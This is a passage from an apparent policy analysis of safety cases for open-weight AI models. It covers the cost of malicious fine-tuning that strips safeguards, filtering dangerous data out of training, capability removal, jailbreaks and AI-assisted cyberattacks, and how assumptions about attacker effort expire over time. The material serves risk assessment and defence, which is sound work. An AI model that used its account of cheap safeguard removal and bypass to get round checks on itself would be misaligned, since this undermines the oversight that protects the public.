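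METR reviewed the plan for these tests. According to its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), OpenAI adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations it received and at least partly addressed the six that METR considered most urgent. METR also noted that scores had passed the baseline on three of four biology tests, so the verdict depended heavily on the fourth, which tested finding errors in protocols.

This approach gives a clearer result than a count of refusals, because it specifies the attacker's budget and measures the capability an attacker can reach with it. But it can underestimate a real attacker. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and they didn't try to train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Their result also describes what skilled people could do in 2025, and the weights will remain available as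 methods improve.

### Making alteration expensive

The other approach is to build a model that is hard to make dangerous. Most attempts add a defence after the main training, and attackers can typically undo it within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried instead to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

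Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing material related to biological threats from the training text. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which removed about 8% of the documents. The other filter sent some of these documents to a second program and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models did as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered text.

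The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of material that had been filtered out, for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. For safety, they measured knowledge related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself.

The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, the computing costs are:

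| Steps of fine-tuning | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | $4 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | $14 |
| 10,000 | 34 | $136 |

An OC3 operation could pay for the longest attack about 7,000 times, and even an OC1 amateur could pay for it seven times. The researchers stopped at 10,000 steps without finding the point at which the defence failed, so that figure is a lower limit. But as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

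A larger model would cost more to alter, because training cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The same attack on a model that used three trillion parameters per token would cost about $59,000, which is too much for an OC2 attacker but only 6% of an OC3 budget.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The data for the attack came from a research project that reportedly spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good training data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time, and that truly hazardous data might be even harder to produce. But $200,000 is only a fifth of an OC3 budget, and nobody has to collect the data again once someone shares it. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents are reducing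 the need for engineering expertise, which would leave cost as the main barrier.

A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This matters less if the attacker could read the text without the model's help. The experiment also used small models that were weaker than others of their size, so it doesn't show how well filtering would work on a leading model.

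How much a developer filters probably matters too. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biological datasets in gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained without this reduction and found no clear difference in biological ability. Halving the documents on a subject may leave a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of them.

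### Later attempts to remove abilities

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after training would rather remove it than train a new model from scratch. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested ways to do this at the AI company Reflection. They wanted a method that would remove one ability, withstand attempts to restore it and leave related skills intact. They tested harmless abilities, such as knowledge of geography and programming in Perl, on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

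No method met all three requirements. Five models lost much of their Perl ability without unacceptable damage to other skills, but fine-tuning on just eight examples restored at least half of what each had lost. Other models refused all 159 geography questions but still picked the right answer from a list of candidates about 91% of the time. Proud and Fram conclude that a safety case for published weights can't currently depend on this kind of removal alone.

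The Chinese company Moonshot applied filtering to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from both the text and the practice tasks used to train the model, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version.

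The filtered model solved about nine-tenths as many tasks as the unfiltered one. Filtering may be less effective for hacking than for biology because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming, a skill Moonshot wanted to preserve. The two scores don't measure how the released model would perform if an attacker trained it on the missing material. A safety case would need to include that third score and the attacker's budget.

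### What developers test before publishing

Few developers publish such a score. In the RAND review *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches instead. Only one of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed, released between January 2025 and April 2026, met the first four approaches, and most met none.

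Tests of deliberate alteration are especially rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it before release as an attacker would. It also calls for tests of other alterations, such as editing the weights directly, removing parts of the model, or steering its internal activity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing the worst case requires malicious fine-tuning, but that researchers don't yet know how to estimate that case rigorously.

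Developers that do run these tests need to describe the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the results of expert red teaming depend on who takes part and what resources they have. Defences are also hard to compare because there is no standard test. *TamperBench* (2026) offers one that tries many settings for each attack, since a defence that survives one badly tuned attack may look much stronger than it is.

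A developer can make time for such tests by delaying publication of the weights. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let selected security partners test its open-weight model GLM-5.3, then gave more people access through an interface, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations. Several of these researchers work at Z.AI, so they have an interest in presenting the release as a good example. Still, the order is sensible because the developer could change its mind at any point before publishing the weights.

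### Counting only the added risk

Developers who publish weights often argue that a safety case should count only the risk a model adds to what attackers can already do. If people can download an equally dangerous model elsewhere, withholding this one protects nobody, while researchers, small companies and defenders lose a useful tool. OpenAI used this argument for gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, at least one existing open model, unaltered, came close to matching an altered version of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

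OpenAI's comparison with open models was cautious, since it maximised the abilities of its own model but not of the others. Its comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI removed o3's refusals for the biology tests to represent what a successful jailbreaker might get. But a real attacker would have to use o3 through an interface where OpenAI could notice and ban them, so an equally capable published model gives attackers more.

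The main objection to judging each release by the risk it adds is that many small additions can sum to an unacceptable total. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than $10 million to expected yearly harm, and considers a total of $50 million unacceptable. Six releases that add $9 million each would all pass, but would add $54 million together. Closed models can also accumulate risk, but their developers can later strengthen safeguards or withdraw access. Publishing a model's weights permanently raises the baseline risk against which the next release is judged.

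The choice of baseline can also decide the result. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models on its hacking test. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro did not raise the best score available, although the version without the cuts would have. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, scored only 33.3%. Moonshot told reporters it aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open releases. It can meet that aim while its own models improve rapidly, provided another company publishes a stronger one first.

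The argument from existing models is sound for a developer deciding whether it would help to withhold another model with a widely available ability, but it is much weaker as a rule for the whole industry. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports UK AISI's warning that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", even though these models trail closed ones by some months.

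An absolute limit would matter most for the first developer to exceed it, since no equally dangerous open model would exist yet. Tse and colleagues would let the limit change with how well society can withstand misuse, for example through better network security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Publishing a given model becomes less dangerous as those defences improve, but the developer can't take the model back if they later weaken.

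Developers could make a gradual rise easier to see by comparing each release with both the best open model available that day and the best one available on a fixed earlier date. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro was 4.7 points below DeepSeek's model and 47.7 points above Kimi K3. A reader who saw only the first comparison would not learn how much more capable Moonshot's published models had become.

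## Revising the assumption as AI makes attacks cheaper

A limit on an attacker's resources is useful only while attackers can do roughly as much with those resources as they could when the limit was set. RAND's 2024 grades define an OC2 attacker as one person with a few weeks and $10,000. If AI agents can do much of a hacker's work for a few dollars an hour, that person can attempt some of what RAND expected only from a crime syndicate.

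In an example with invented numbers, ten professionals work for three months, as in an OC3 operation, and put in about 4,800 hours. If AI agents do 95% of the work at $2 for each hour they replace, they cost $9,120, and one person can do the remaining 240 hours in six weeks. The operation then fits within OC2's limits on people, time and money. But the attacker still needs the skill to do those 240 hours of work, and AI doesn't provide a senior researcher's access, which RAND also puts in OC3.

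### Labour, expertise and discovery

AI can make attacks cheaper in several ways, and each affects a different part of a safety argument.

| Effect | Example | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper labour | An expert runs ten searches for the price of one | What the attacker's dollars and hours can buy |
| Wider access to expertise | A beginner completes a step that used to need an expert | The skill limit and the number of possible attackers |
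| New discoveries | An AI system finds a flaw that nobody knew about | The effort to break, for everyone who learns of the flaw |

A company that only multiplied the attacker's assumed budget would account for cheaper labour but nothing else. Wider access to expertise also increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, which raises the expected harm even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. A discovery can also suddenly reduce the effort needed to break a system, as the cryptographic flaws announced in December 2026 might for anyone who rediscovers them.

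### What attacks cost in tests

UK AISI tests AI hacking agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its hardest, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range took five months to build, and UK AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer than it did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

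| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50. At the median price, an OC1 amateur's $1,000 would pay for five successful runs, and an OC2 professional's $10,000 would pay for 59. However, UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. An attacker using the public version would also have to pay for a jailbreak and might lose accounts to bans.

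These results are part of a rapid trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released in April substantially exceeded even that faster trend. AISI says its fitted curve is an imperfect model and not a prediction. It also limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, so its results understate what an attacker could get from a leading model by using more tokens.

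Progress on real software has been less complete. The testing company Irregular tests whether models can find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The best human attackers may therefore still have abilities that nobody can buy from an AI company, which matters most for a claim about OC5.

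The clearest evidence of wider access to expertise comes from attacks on flaws that developers have already fixed. Software makers often publish a fix before it reaches users, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out how to exploit the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested this at the research group Epoch AI with Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious webpage with one of those versions.

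The model worked without human input. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say such attacks used to take significant time and expertise, or special access to leading models. The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome. In a similar study, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Anthropic concludes that the shortage of people who can reverse-engineer software mostly no longer limits attackers at this step. Attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

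Skilled people probably still gain more from AI tools than novices do. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the growing danger to AI use by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". A randomized trial comparing people working with and without AI can measure how much it helps at each skill level. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes such a trial, commissioned by UK AISI, with 157 participants. The trial ended in January 2026, before models improved greatly that spring, so a company using its results should treat them as a lower limit for current models.

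### Evidence from real attacks

For much of 2026, officials warned of attacks they weren't yet seeing. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

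The attackers combined software that lets AI agents run an attack, much of it designed for red teaming, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes an earlier automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

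The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more exhaustive than those by people without AI tools, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This suggests that AI helped more by making labour cheaper than by making new discoveries. An AI agent can check every server a company owns, so an attacker is more likely to find the one forgotten password, even if that password is no easier to guess.

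This evidence may be biased. The NCSC says that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but that future ones may not be. An attacker who used AI to find a new flaw and then moved quietly would be less likely to appear in the NCSC's reports. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign with an AI-developed zero-day exploit, so at least one group has tried to use such a flaw.

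The NCSC's findings are a good reason for a safety case about model weights to assume more attempts and to stop relying on amateurs to overlook small mistakes. They are weaker evidence that OC2 attackers can now defeat a well-run SL3 system.

### How long before anyone can use it

A new hacking ability usually appears first in a closed model and only later in an open-weight one. The delay gives defenders time to prepare.

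Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's October estimate of this delay. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, scored 160 on an index that combines several hacking tests. That put it between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so it was six to seven months behind. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so the estimate is rough.

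On its own tests, UK AISI measured a shorter delay of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In December, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the delay was about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges, though neither model completed UK AISI's hardest range.

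The delay also depends on the ability. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind closed models on a general measure. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, but lower at building exploits for real flaws. A company should use the delay for the ability its argument depends on, and plan for the short end of the range.

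GPT-6 Astra, which can solve Zero Energy, was on Epoch AI's index by October 23, 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one should match it by about May 2027. A safety case written in December 2026 might assume that amateurs can't attack a network like Zero Energy, but on that timeline anyone with the right hardware could try less than six months later.

Some attackers won't have to wait six months. The NCSC reports that criminals already get access to closed models through illegal resellers, and UK AISI's specialists repeatedly found jailbreaks for hacking with GPT-5.6 within hours. Six months is therefore closer to the longest time a defender can count on than to the shortest.

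The open model may also be cheaper to use when it arrives. UK AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both models in the pair always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker running a model on private hardware would pay a different amount.

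### AI also makes defence cheaper

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. The head of the NCSC says in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Linux's developers fixed more than a thousand in its core in one month. Another NCSC official, quoted by Expert Insights, says AI is helping the British government uncover flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* notes that AI can also help defenders detect and respond to intruders.

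Defenders can sometimes rule out a type of flaw by proving mathematically that a program doesn't have it. A proof covers every input within its scope, which no amount of red teaming can do. If AI can write such proofs easily, many more defenders could use them.

A proof can be narrow in scope, though. It might show that a program can't crash with a memory error, but only if the program runs a single thread and the input is below a set size. A real product may use the same code outside those conditions. The proof also wouldn't cover other kinds of flaw, the rest of a company's software, or a thief who bribes an employee. Nobody can yet write such a proof for a language model's safeguards, because there is no precise mathematical definition of a dangerous answer.

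Finding and fixing flaws faster can help attackers for a while. They can study each published fix to learn how to attack people who haven't updated, so a thousand fixes in a month give them a thousand chances. RAND's lowest security level usually allows two weeks to install updates. That delay was easier to justify when turning a fix into an attack took a rare specialist than it is when a model can do it for $1,000.

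Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because companies can't yet rely on AI systems to defend networks unsupervised. An attacker loses little if an agent breaks something, but a defender's agent could shut down the business. Lambert, who had doubted the danger from open models, reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a wave of serious flaws became public in October. His best guess was that defenders had responded by putting more people and resources into fixing them.

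If both sides eventually have equally good AI, the remaining differences will matter more. According to a RUSI commentary, the advantage will move to niche skills, operations that combine hacking with physical action, and insiders. More of the risk would then come from the planted agents and break-ins that RAND lists as attack routes, and a company that had spent only on software defences would be unprepared for them.

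### Working out an expiry date

A measured effort to break should come with a date after which the company no longer relies on it. If a barrier takes *E*<sub>0</sub> hours to break today and the effort halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it takes

*E*(*t*) = *E*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>.

If the effort needed to break a safeguard halves every six months, a safeguard that takes 1,000 hours to break now will take 500 hours in six months and 250 in a year. A safety case that assumes attackers will work for at most 200 hours stops holding when the required effort falls to 200 hours, which happens after 6 × log<sub>2</sub>(1,000/200), or about 14, months.

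| Effort halves every | Effort after a year | Falls to 200 hours after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63 hours | 7 months |
| 6 months | 250 hours | 14 months |
| 12 months | 500 hours | 28 months |

If the company needs three months to strengthen its defences, it should start by month 11 in the middle case. It should also avoid counting the same change twice. Cutting the barrier from 1,000 hours to 250 has the same effect as raising the attacker's budget from 200 hours to 800, so the company should make only one of these adjustments.

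The six-month figure is an illustration, as nobody has measured a general halving time for the effort to break AI safeguards. UK AISI's doubling times measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how many human hours an attack still takes. Some of the work in an attack may be impossible to automate. If 150 of the 1,000 hours need a person and only the other 850 halve every six months, the total takes about two years to fall to 200 hours, and these savings alone can never bring it below 150.

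Defences can improve as well. If a company doubled the strength of its safeguards every 12 months while attackers' progress halved the effort needed every six, the effort needed would halve every 12 months overall. The company's safety case would last 28 months instead of 14. The developer of an open-weight model can't strengthen the safeguards on copies it has already published. To keep out an attacker who spends 200 hours for two years after release, those safeguards would have to withstand 3,200 hours of effort on the day of release.

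A smooth curve also can't predict a sudden break, such as a new discovery or the release of a jailbreak that someone had kept private. A safety argument with an expiry date therefore needs a list of events that would make it expire sooner.

### What should reopen the assumption

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A closed model passes a stated threshold for a dangerous ability | How long until an open-weight model can match it |
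| An open-weight model gains an ability that the safety case assumed attackers lacked | Skill, people and the number of attackers |
| Someone publishes or sells a working jailbreak, exploit or attack tool | Marginal cost |
| Testers need less than half the time they needed before | Effort to break and its halving time |
| A security agency reports a change in real attacks | Number of attempts and the grade of attacker |
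| The company adds a data centre, supplier or route to the model | Prior access |
| The expiry date is three months away | Everything |

The events that prompt a company to reopen its safety case have to be specific enough that people can agree whether one has happened. OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber ability is fairly specific. A model meets it by developing working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below this threshold and GPT-6.2 Astra to have reached it. A company whose safety case assumed that only a state could do these things should have reopened the case then, even if it had no connection with OpenAI.

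A warning from an official agency is less precise but can draw on evidence that companies don't have. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A safety case could name the agencies whose warnings would be reason to revise its assumption about attacker effort, so that nobody has to argue about this when a warning appears.

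The staff who test the model and track attackers will usually notice a change first, so they should be able to start a review of the assumption without asking permission. A named person who can restrict the model, and whose pay doesn't depend on its sales, should then decide whether the old assumption still holds. For state-backed attackers, that person needs advice from a government agency, because the company will know little about what those attackers can do.

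The company should also decide in advance what happens if the review runs late. It could set a one-month deadline, as Clymer and colleagues do for responding to rising risk. If the deadline passes without a decision, the safety case should lapse and the company should restrict whatever the case had permitted. Otherwise the company could keep relying on an outdated budget by never finishing the review.
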